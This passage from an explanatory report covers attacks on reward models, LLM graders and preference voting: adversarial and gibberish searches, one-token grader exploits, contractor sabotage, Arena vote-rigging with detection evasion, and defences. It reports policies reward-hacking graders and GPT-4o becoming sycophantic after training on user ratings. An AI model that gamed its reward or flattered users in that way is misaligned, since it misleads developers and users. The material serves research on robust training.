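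They tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and searches of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence of sharply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. The pattern also held when random disagreement reversed 34% of the labels, but an attacker would choose which labels to reverse.

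Both studies use a reward model as the final judge, so they cannot detect errors that it shares with the models it trained. Over-optimization also lowers quality in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

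### Searching where two reward models disagree

Best-of-N finds undeserved high scores only by chance. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to search for answers that receive them. A high score alone does not show whether an answer deserves it, so their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model. If the target reward model scores an answer highly and the second model scores it very low, the answer probably exploits a flaw in the target.

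Let $R_1$ be the target's score, $R_2$ the second model's score and $T$ the average score the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. The searching model earns

$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T\\ R_1-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to between 8 and 12, so among answers above the threshold, the search mainly favours those with a low second score. In a test with a simulated gold reward, weighting the scores equally cut the success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

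They then attacked three leading public reward models. An attack succeeded if it found an answer that the target scored higher than one an independent judge considered better. The last column shows the result of training a policy on the target's scores for too long.

| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Overlong training, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
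| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Four people judged 50 pairs for each method. The AI judge's 24% for Llama-Nemotron stands out, because the people found more than three times as many successes. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the answers found by the search may fool the AI judges too. That seems especially plausible here, because the judge and the target both come from the Llama family.

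Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. Some attacks involving Skywork transferred weakly, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models. An attacker therefore usually needs access to the reward model they want to exploit.

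The results also explain why disagreement between reward models is a poor warning sign for ordinary answers. In the simulated test, its correlation with quality was near zero for ordinary answers (−0.05) but strongly negative for the answers Adv-RM found (−0.70). Penalizing disagreement throughout training would therefore add noise to the scores of ordinary answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that averaging several reward models reduces the exploitation of reward errors but doesn't eliminate it, and takes a lot of compute. It proposes a more cautious version of best-of-N that needs only one reward model. Adv-RM has a related limit, because it misses bad answers that both reward models overrate.

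### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

A search that produces only nonsense does not need a second reward model, because no reward model should score nonsense highly. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers, replaced each token with another according to a fixed rule, and scored the result with the target reward model. They then used GRPO to train the language model on the scores. The attack does not require the reward model's weights or gradients.

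The experiments used two rules. One interprets the token numbers using a different model's vocabulary, and the other shuffles the vocabulary. The targets were two 8-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. Each trained attack produced eight answers to each of 100 prompts.

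| Text scored | Llama version, average score | Outscored GPT-5 | Qwen version, average score | Outscored GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Nonsense, different vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Nonsense, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between 33.6 and 17.5 means that the nonsense would win about 10 million comparisons for every one it lost. Random tokens scored low, so the reward model does not give high scores to text just because it is unfamiliar. Shuffling alone does not explain the result either, since the average score before training was −18.2. Training found particular patterns of tokens that the reward model scores too highly.

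Length also mattered in one attack on the Llama version. The nonsense scored more than 30 at its full 2,048 tokens, but about 7 when Zhang and colleagues cut it off at 1,792. A developer could look for such sudden jumps by scoring answers at several lengths, although the researchers measured this effect for only one target and one rule.

The search ran without a KL penalty. With one, ordinary training would probably not have reached these answers. Suppose the starting policy gives each of the 2,048 tokens in one nonsense answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, so that the answer's log-probability is about −18,900. By the formula for the optimal policy, a 26-point lead in reward adds $26/\tau$ to its log-odds against ordinary answers. That is 52 when $\tau=0.5$ and 2,600 when $\tau=0.01$, both far less than 18,900. Other nonsense answers would add to the total probability, but an ordinary policy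 would also have to write one before training could reinforce it. In the experiment, the token replacement made every answer nonsense from the start.

The result therefore shows only that the reward model would not prevent RLHF from turning a chatbot's answers into nonsense, not that this will happen. The protection has to come from the starting policy and the penalty, which protect much less against short, natural text. If a policy always writes one answer that had a starting probability of one in a million, its KL distance from the starting policy is only $\ln 1{,}000{,}000\approx13.8$. At $\tau=0.01$, the penalty is 0.14 points of reward, which is small if the answer usually earns a full point.

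### Language models as graders

Such short answers have ruined an ordinary training run. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, as a grader that replied yes or no to whether the policy's answer to a question matched a reference answer. Although nobody had designed an attack, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases that usually introduce a solution, and the grader accepted them. The average answer shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL distance surged, so a developer monitoring either would have noticed the collapse.

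Zhao and colleagues then tested ten answers with no content, including blank space, punctuation and opening phrases in several languages. The table shows how often graders marked them correct across five sets of questions. The worst case is the highest rate for any one answer on any one set.

| Grader | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
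| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, a 7B model trained for grading | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, the same with extra training | 0.1% | 2.9% |

All of these general models are now old, so the percentages should not be taken as estimates for current graders. A low average also gives little assurance in training, because a policy can exploit a single answer that gets an undeserved high score.

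Within the Qwen2.5 family, the largest graders were easier to fool than the medium-sized ones. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, attributes this to larger models being more likely to solve the question themselves instead of judging the submitted answer. One of Zhao and colleagues' tests supports this explanation. When they removed the question and left only the two answers to compare, Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on harder mathematics. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so the explanation is probably incomplete. Many of these questions also can't be graded fairly without seeing them.

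Asking the grader to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. Majority voting increases the error rate when each vote is wrong more than half the time. If five independent votes are each wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

Extra training worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 first sentences from written solutions, labelled them all as incorrect answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. They kept the ten test answers out of the new examples. The resulting model, Master-RM-7B, accepted the test answers almost none of the time and still agreed closely with human graders. But most of the improvement over Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary grading examples, which alone reduced false acceptances from 12.6% to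 1.1%.

An automated search can also find answers that no researcher has thought to test. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searches short sequences to which the grader assigns high probability, without starting from any known examples. Across six open graders, it found sets of sequences with false-acceptance rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and dataset, compared with 54% to 72% for a list compiled by hand. Because these sequences are fairly natural, a policy could plausibly write them during training, unlike the long nonsense that Zhang and colleagues found.

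### Who can query a scorer

The developer's training program has the most access to the reward model. It continually submits answers and receives scores, so the policy can exploit the reward model even if no outsider has seen it. Participants in decentralised training may also see how the group scores their answers.

If a reward model's weights are public, anyone can search it on their own computer, where the developer cannot limit the number of queries or notice the attack. Developers who choose a public reward model from a leaderboard therefore make attacks easier to prepare. Bukharin and colleagues note that developers also use reward models to select training data and check a deployed model's answers. An attacker who contributes to a dataset could search for bad examples that the reward model will select.

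The nonsense attack needs a reward model's scores but not its weights, so a user of a scoring service can run it if the service returns precise numbers and allows many requests. One pass over the 10,000 training prompts that Zhang and colleagues used requires 80,000 scores. A service could make the attack harder by limiting requests or rounding scores. An attacker might then search a public model instead, but the poor transfer between Adv-RM's targets suggests that many of the resulting answers would fail against the service.

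### Training on the failures

A developer can run the same searches and train the reward model to reject the bad answers found. Bukharin and colleagues paired each bad answer with a normal one, marked the normal one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds of this, Adv-RM no longer worked.

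As with backdoors, a small number of pairs may be enough because hardly any honest labels counteract them. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the trained policies worse, perhaps because the answers found were too similar.

Policies trained with the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. In the simulated test, their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was more stable training. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Bukharin and colleagues tested robustness mainly with the attack they had trained against, and nobody has reported running the nonsense attack on these hardened models.

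Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also look for good answers that score too low. Their method, REFORM, uses a policy trained to write preferred answers. Among the most probable next tokens at each step, it favours those that lower the reward model's score. To find bad answers that score too high, REFORM uses a policy trained on flipped labels and favours tokens that raise the score.

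REFORM applies this search only to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs have the most influence. It keeps the new answers that the reward model ranks wrongly and adds them to the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained models on answers with padding, repeated phrases, misspellings or unusual capitalization. On average, these changes reduced their accuracy less than that of ordinary reward models, and accuracy on unchanged answers did not fall.

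REFORM relies on an answer staying good or bad while the search changes its score. If the search spoils a good answer, retraining teaches the reward model to overrate it. Pathmanathan and Huang checked the answers with two strong language models and suggest adding human labels. They also found that simpler methods were about as good as REFORM at finding overrated bad answers. REFORM was clearly better at finding underrated good ones, which matter less to an attacker looking for undeserved rewards.

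Some developers replace the single score with a rubric, a list of requirements that a grader checks one by one. The reward is the share of requirements the answer meets. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If the rubric covers only the capital, the answer earns full marks.

Their system, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training begins. A language model writes a flawed answer that meets every requirement in the rubric, and a separate judge confirms the flaw is serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the flawed answer loses marks and a reviewer approves the new wording. This process repeats for up to seven rounds. The finished rubrics are hardly longer than the originals, which suggests the revisions mostly make existing requirements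 more precise.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out the flawed answers.

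They also used the rubrics to train three small policies and compared the results on five measures. RubricArmor did best in 13 of the 15 cases, sometimes by very little. On one test that corrects for answer length, it raised the smallest policy's win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the next-best method. For the strongest policy, RubricArmor scored 42.4% and the next-best method scored 42.2%.

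These comparisons measure the quality of the policies' answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the policies exploited their rubrics less. The system also needs several rounds of model calls for every prompt, and a mistake by its quality judge can end up in the rubric. Training may still uncover gaps that the attacking model missed, because that model had at most seven attempts per rubric and a policy may make thousands.

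## Live systems: contractors, user ratings and public votes

In the experiments, scripts usually supplied the false labels, and the researchers knew which were false. On live systems, contractors, chatbot users and visitors to public leaderboards supply the judgements, which outsiders rarely see. Most of the evidence about these systems therefore comes from journalists, developers' accounts and simulations based on published votes.

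### Contractors who cheat

OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the answers. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that several contractors had been dismissed by their employers for using AI to do this work. Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, such projects can involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said dismissals for AI use were common but gave no figures.

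Some contractors review the work of others. Their instructions forbid AI-detection programs as unreliable, and also forbid reviewers to use any AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers are told to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and never explain their suspicions, because the worker could then hide the signs of AI use. These signs include repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Most of them appear only in written work. If a contractor only chooses the better of two answers and asks a chatbot which to pick, speed is almost the only sign a reviewer can check.

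Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people for AI training. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. It did not say what happens to the labels those workers have already supplied.

Labels copied from a chatbot can do more damage than careless ones because they repeat the same errors. If 30 of the 100 raters in the earlier example ask the same chatbot and it picks B, the effect is the same as if they had conspired to choose B.

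Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and admitted to sabotage. This person sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of other people were also rating. The effect is indeed small if everyone judges the same pair. If one rater in 100 always reverses their honest choice, A's expected vote falls from 80 to 79.4, and the policy's odds fall from 16 to 1 to about 15 to 1. But if each pair gets only one label, no other ratings offset the saboteur's on the pairs they judge.

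This is a first-hand account of adversarial labelling, but it comes from one anonymous person. It does not show how many false labels the person supplied or whether any company trained on them. The method was also crude, and a supervisor who gave some of the same pairs to several people would soon notice it. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, so someone who reversed every choice would agree with them only about 27% of the time.

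An earlier case at Scale AI, which supplied Google with training data, involved far more people. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 Inc. magazine report on it. Scale intended to staff one Google programme with subject experts, but internal documents from between March 2023 and April 2024 describe a flood of gibberish, false information and text copied from ChatGPT. A former manager said that nobody checked backgrounds or degrees, and that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some people Scale caught returned by disguising their location.

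Scale tried to exclude workers from certain countries, including Kenya and Venezuela, and advised supervisors to use an AI-detection tool. OpenAI's reviewers must avoid such tools. A Scale spokesperson said the report contained many inaccuracies and the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. If those safeguards worked, the spam described in the documents did not reach customers. Landymore wonders how much spam reached Google's models but has no evidence that any did.

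These workers apparently wanted to be paid for as little effort as possible, not to change a model's outputs, but a saboteur could have used the same gaps. Someone who can return after a ban can also supply more labels than a per-worker limit would allow.

TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports Business Insider's finding that Scale managed projects for major clients in public Google Docs. Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, including confidential instruction manuals for Google's work, and anyone with the link could edit some of them. An attacker who changed a manual could make honest annotators prefer the wrong answers. Because the annotators would all follow the same instructions, their labels would agree, and comparing them would not expose the problem.

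### Ratings that changed GPT-4o

The clearest evidence that user ratings can change a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released in April 2025. The update unintentionally made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

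OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the model's sycophancy to the company's focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a few days later, explained that the company trains its models on several reward signals and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

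This can happen even if the ratings stay the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.5 points higher on user ratings, and the reference model gives them equal probability. With $\tau=0.1$ and only the primary signal, the optimal policy prefers the frank answer by 20 to 1. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, this falls to 4 to 1. At 50%, the policy prefers the flattering answer by 2.7 to 1.

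OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and neither account compares the updated model with a version trained without the ratings. It is therefore unclear how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

The final checks failed partly because one relied on the same kind of feedback. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used it. The results of OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. False ratings could mislead a developer in the same way if the attacker's accounts supplied feedback for both the training and the test.

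OpenAI does not suggest that anyone manipulated the ratings. The episode shows that ratings from many users can change a model, but not that a few hostile accounts could do so. Many users prefer agreement, so their ratings push the model in the same direction across millions of conversations. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the attacker has to supply all the pressure towards a false claim.

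A false claim about one company would be harder to notice than flattery in every conversation. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, consider withholding a model because of its behaviour, and let volunteers try some models before release. These steps should help it catch broad changes in a model's personality, but volunteers may never ask about the attacker's topic. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which might make a single false rating less useful to an attacker.

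### How an arena ranks models

Public leaderboards collect preferences openly, so researchers can study attacks on them using real votes. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. In each contest, called a battle, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to give each language model a score, and ranks the language models by score.

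A lead of 400 points on the arena's scale means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a model has fought $n$ battles against equally strong opponents. A new win pulls its score up with a strength of ½, and each earlier battle resists with a strength of ¼ per unit of change. If the other scores stay fixed, the win adds about

$$\frac{1/2}{n/4}\times\frac{400}{\ln 10}\approx\frac{347}{n}\ \text{points}$$

A model with 20,000 battles therefore needs about 58 extra wins to gain one point, and a model with 77,500 needs about 223, so false votes move a new model's score more easily than an established one's.

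An attacker first has to work out which models wrote the answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that asking "Who are you?" usually reveals a model's family, but the site discards votes when an answer names the model. They therefore collected 50 answers to each test prompt from each of 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate at telling whether an answer came from the target model. Mathematics questions and prompts in languages other than English worked especially well.

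### Three simulations with real votes

Huang and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker votes for a target model whenever it appears and otherwise leaves without voting. They added such votes to a log of 1.7 million real ones. Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 false votes, while moving the last of 129 models up four places took 381.

The attacker must also start many battles that do not include the target. With 129 models and two in each battle, a given model appears about once in 65 battles, so casting the 3,127 votes required 206,000 battles.

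In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) avoid wasting battles that don't include the target model by voting in those too. If a weak model beats the target's closest rival, the rival's score falls and the target may overtake it. For each battle, the attacker considers every possible vote and chooses the one that most improves the target's score relative to the model just above it. An attacker who has only the public scores can estimate these effects almost as well as one who has the full voting log.

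The table shows the average gain for six models that started around 92nd place.

| False votes | Voting only when the target appears | Voting in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 place | 5 places |
| 20,000 | 5 places | 10 places |
| 50,000 | 13 places | 22 places |

The attack still raised the target model by five or six places when the target never appeared in the attacker's battles. It raised the target by four to six places when the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles. Min and colleagues also tested their classifier on answers from the real site. It recognised each of three models in 22 to 30 out of 30 attempts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

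In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added up to 10,000 false votes to a smaller log of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. The largest rise was 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than 10. They also tested a simple rule of voting for the target if it appears and otherwise for the weaker model. This raised models by up to 15 places without recalculating the scores, and it worked particularly well near the top of the leaderboard.

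| | Huang and colleagues | Min and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real votes | 1.7 million | 1.7 million | 100,000 |
| Result | 5th to 1st | 10 places on average, for six models | 20 places in the best case |
| False votes | 3,127 | 20,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| Battles started | 206,000 | 20,000 | Up to 10,000 |

Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. Huang and colleagues' summary figure of roughly a thousand votes leaves out the many battles in which the attacker abstains, while Min and colleagues count every battle. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of false votes can improve a ranking, but the smallest of their detailed totals is 5,000 votes to rise five places, or about 1,000 per place.

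Fleisig and colleagues also varied the size of the vote log from a quarter to twice the original, reusing votes for the larger versions. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion. Arena's main text leaderboard now has more than five million votes, so 10% would mean about 500,000 false votes.

The log's size is only part of the explanation. Min and colleagues raised a model 10 places with false votes equal to only about 1% of the log. They ranked more than twice as many models, and when scores are close together, a small gain can move a model past several others. Fleisig and colleagues found that the best predictor of a model's rise was the number of models up to 50 points above it. When Min and colleagues tried 22 other models, most higher in the table, the average gain was only about two places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, and Llama 3.1 8B did not move.

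### Manipulation with honest votes

Fleisig and colleagues also found ways to distort a ranking without lying about which answer is better. One is to submit prompts in a language or subject where the target model does well. In their simulation, prompts in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. Someone who checked the votes would find nothing wrong, because the target did give the better answers.

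The gains may be exaggerated. The researchers created the extra votes by copying real battles in the chosen language, and they accepted languages with as few as 20 battles. A model that was lucky in those 20 would keep the same record through thousands of copies, whereas new prompts would gradually reveal its true strength. This fits the finding that the attack worked better when the chosen language had fewer battles. But when the researchers used broader categories, such as mathematics and creative writing, they still found gains of up to 14 places.

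Another method is to enter extra models that usually lose to the target but beat its rivals. This exploits a known weakness of the Borda count, a voting rule that Bradley-Terry rankings resemble. Adding ten copies of a suitable model raised targets by up to 15 places, but by fewer than three on average. Combining this method with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places.

### Making manipulation more expensive

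Huang and colleagues told the arena's developers about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already used bot protection, limits on voting and checks for suspicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to stop automated programs. To compare defences, they estimate the cost of an attack with $N$ actions as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

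where $m$ is the number of actions the site allows per account and $\lceil\ \rceil$ means rounding up. The classifiers that identify the target cost about $440. Without defences, this would be almost the entire cost.

If the site allowed 100 battles per account, moving the fifth-placed model to first would take 2,060 accounts. The site could also reject repeated prompts, so that an attacker would need a new one for each of the 206,000 battles. Huang and colleagues train a separate classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, so this would cost about $453,000.

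Min and colleagues' attack weakens both defences. At 100 battles per account, an attacker needs only 50 accounts to cast their 5,000 votes. Their classifier also works on prompts outside its training data, so the attacker does not need a new one for new prompts.

A site can also look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. This catches an attacker who votes at random in battles without the target model, but one who follows the public ranking in those battles looks normal. Huang and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the published scores, so that an attacker who follows them votes differently from honest users. Adding more noise catches more attackers but makes the ranking less useful.

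Min and colleagues found a more efficient way to avoid detection. When their attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. They also tested a filter that discards votes against models that past results strongly favour to win. Even when the filter rejected every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the attack still gained six or seven places. Such a filter also distorts an honest ranking. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter deletes the other 25% of the votes and makes the stronger model appear to win every new battle.

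Fleisig and colleagues counter the use of extra models by giving more weight to wins by models that already perform well. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but raised the average gain from 2.74 to 2.81. To limit the effect of chosen prompts, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. They also advise sites to stop visitors from viewing many battles without voting. That would hinder Huang and colleagues' attacker, who abstains most of the time, but not one who votes in every battle.

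Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this stops someone who can hire enough real people. The potential reward is also growing. According to DeFi Rate, the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket will settle markets using Arena's text leaderboard on December 31, 2026. Their checks are two hours apart, so an attacker with a large bet would only need to keep a model in first place briefly.

### From votes to trained models

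Each battle with a winner produces a preference pair, so false votes could poison the ranking and any model trained on those pairs.

The arena has long shared such data. In its early policy, LMSYS (2024), which created the site, promised to publish 20% of the votes periodically, with the prompts and answers. It also offered companies that wanted to improve their models early access to battles involving those models. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, with the models' names. Names and votes are enough to recalculate a ranking, but training on preferences also requires the prompts and answers. Arena now says it shares conversations in public datasets and with companies "working to improve AI".

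These policies allow companies to train on arena data but don't show which ones have. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* argues that some companies can train on far more of this data than others, and that releasing all of it would make the competition fairer. Releasing it would also expose more models to any false votes. AI Directory, summarising a TechCrunch article, reports an experiment in which training on more arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena voters' preferences can evidently affect a model strongly, at least on tests that resemble the arena.

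Sacra's *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure* reports that Arena trained Max, a router that chooses which language model answers each request, on more than five million votes. Votes that wrongly favour a model could lead such a router to choose it more often, even if no language model is trained on them.

An attacker who rigs a ranking would probably poison the preference data only crudely. Fleisig and colleagues' simple rule favours the weaker model in most battles, so it produces many flipped labels, but the flips depend on the models' names rather than on what the answers say. A model trained on these labels would likely get worse overall or come to favour the target's style. To plant a particular claim, an attacker would need to choose prompts that produce it and vote for the answers that contain it, much as Hillel and colleagues' attacker does with ratings.

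Votes can also influence which model a company releases. Arena lets companies test several unreleased versions anonymously, collects at least 1,000 votes on each and reports the results privately. Picking the version with the highest score is a form of best-of-N, with voters in place of the reward model. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would score about 17 points too high. Arena marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which should remove this advantage.

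Collecting new votes does not remove an advantage that comes from appealing to voters' tastes. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta had not made it clear that the version of Llama 4 it entered was customised for human preference. LMArena changed its rules in response. It did not accuse Meta of casting false votes, and Meta would not have needed them if honest voters preferred the customised answers.

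### Why an attack could go unreported

None of these episodes is a confirmed case of targeted poisoning, in which someone uses false preferences to give a production model a behaviour of their choosing. The anonymous saboteur described no particular goal, the GPT-4o ratings were apparently sincere, and the leaderboard attacks were simulations. Chatbot Arena said in a note included in Huang and colleagues' paper that, as of January 2025, it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. But the same paper shows that a careful attacker could pass one of the most obvious checks.

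A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. The contractors who spoke to Cox did so anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press. A company that finds false labels can quietly remove them and has little reason to announce it. If it misses them, a backdoor may never appear in ordinary use, and a false claim may look like any other chatbot mistake. If each successful attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that ten such attacks all stayed hidden.

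Targeted attacks may also be rare. The known cheats mostly wanted to earn money with less effort, and planting a particular behaviour takes more work than honest labelling. Someone who only wants harmful answers from a chatbot may find it easier to use an open model or look for a prompt that gets past the chatbot's safeguards.

Even a developer would find deliberate manipulation hard to confirm. OpenAI had access to its own training data and still could not say exactly how much the thumbs-up ratings had contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. To prove that an annotator had planted a behaviour, an investigator would need to know which labels that person supplied, retrain the model without them and check whether the behaviour disappeared. The investigator would also need evidence of intent.

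## Tests of defences: screening data, checking annotators, auditing models

Tracing a planted behaviour back to one annotator is slow and may be inconclusive, so a developer would rather stop false labels before training begins. The first chance to do this is during labelling.

### Checking annotators

A common way to check annotators is to hide test questions with known answers among the real ones. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, describe labelling platforms that use such questions along with a trust score for each labeller. A handful of test questions will expose someone who answers at random, but it takes far longer to catch someone who lies only on selected questions.

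Suppose honest annotators get 95% of the test questions right, and a dishonest annotator reverses a random 5% of their answers. The dishonest annotator gets 90.5% right. To catch four in five dishonest annotators while wrongly accusing one honest annotator in 20, the developer needs about 180 test questions per person. For a team of 40, that means 7,200 paid judgements that add nothing to the training data, and the developer would still wrongly accuse about two people.

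Comparing annotators with one another requires no prepared answers, but it is much less efficient. Reaching the same accuracy would take about 2,300 comparisons per person if honest annotators disagree as often as InstructGPT's did. Both checks miss an annotator who lies only about prompts that contain a trigger or mention a certain brand, unless the developer happens to test those prompts.

Collecting several labels for each pair limits the damage without identifying anyone. If a share $p$ of the raters is hostile, the developer assigns raters at random and honest raters always agree, a majority of three gives the wrong verdict on

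$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

of the pairs. With $p=5\%$ this is 0.7%, compared with 5% for single labels. A majority of five brings it down to 0.1%. The price is three or five times as many judgements, or a third or a fifth as many pairs for the same money.

Hostile raters who always lie are easy to spot in this scheme, because on 90% of their pairs both other raters are honest and outvote them. If hostile raters can coordinate, they can choose to lie only on pairs that two of them share. They still corrupt the same 0.7% of pairs but are never outvoted when they lie, and the honest third rater looks like the unreliable one.

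Letting raters choose their own tasks is worse. Every 100 pairs receive 300 labels, and the hostile raters supply 15 of them. If they arrange to work in twos on the same pairs, they can decide seven or eight pairs in every 100. The developer then gets more corrupted pairs than with one label per pair, while paying for three times as many labels.

Disagreement among honest raters also weakens the vote. In the next table, 5% of the raters are hostile and always choose the less popular answer. The last two columns show how many percentage points these hostile raters add to the share of pairs on which that answer wins.

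| Honest raters who choose the popular answer | One label per pair | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 84% | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 4.5 |

If all pairs were equally hard, InstructGPT's agreement rate would correspond to the third row, where voting hardly reduces the attackers' influence. On harder pairs, voting increases their influence, because a single hostile vote often breaks a tie between two honest raters. An attacker who knows this will concentrate on hard pairs, as RankPoison did for other reasons.

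Majority voting also understates minority opinion. Where honest raters split 80 to 20, a majority of three raters picks the popular answer about 90% of the time, so the reward model learns a stronger preference than people have. The developer can avoid this by training on all three labels separately, but 5% of the labels then remain false.

Having different people write the prompts and rank the answers, as Rando and Tramèr suggest, may be a more cost-effective defence against backdoors. If 5% of each group is hostile and the developer assigns raters at random, only one triggered prompt in 20 reaches a hostile rater. The poisoned share of the data falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the triggered prompts have 19 honest labels for every false one. The developer buys no extra labels, though raters must read conversations that somebody else wrote.

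### Poison that honest raters approve

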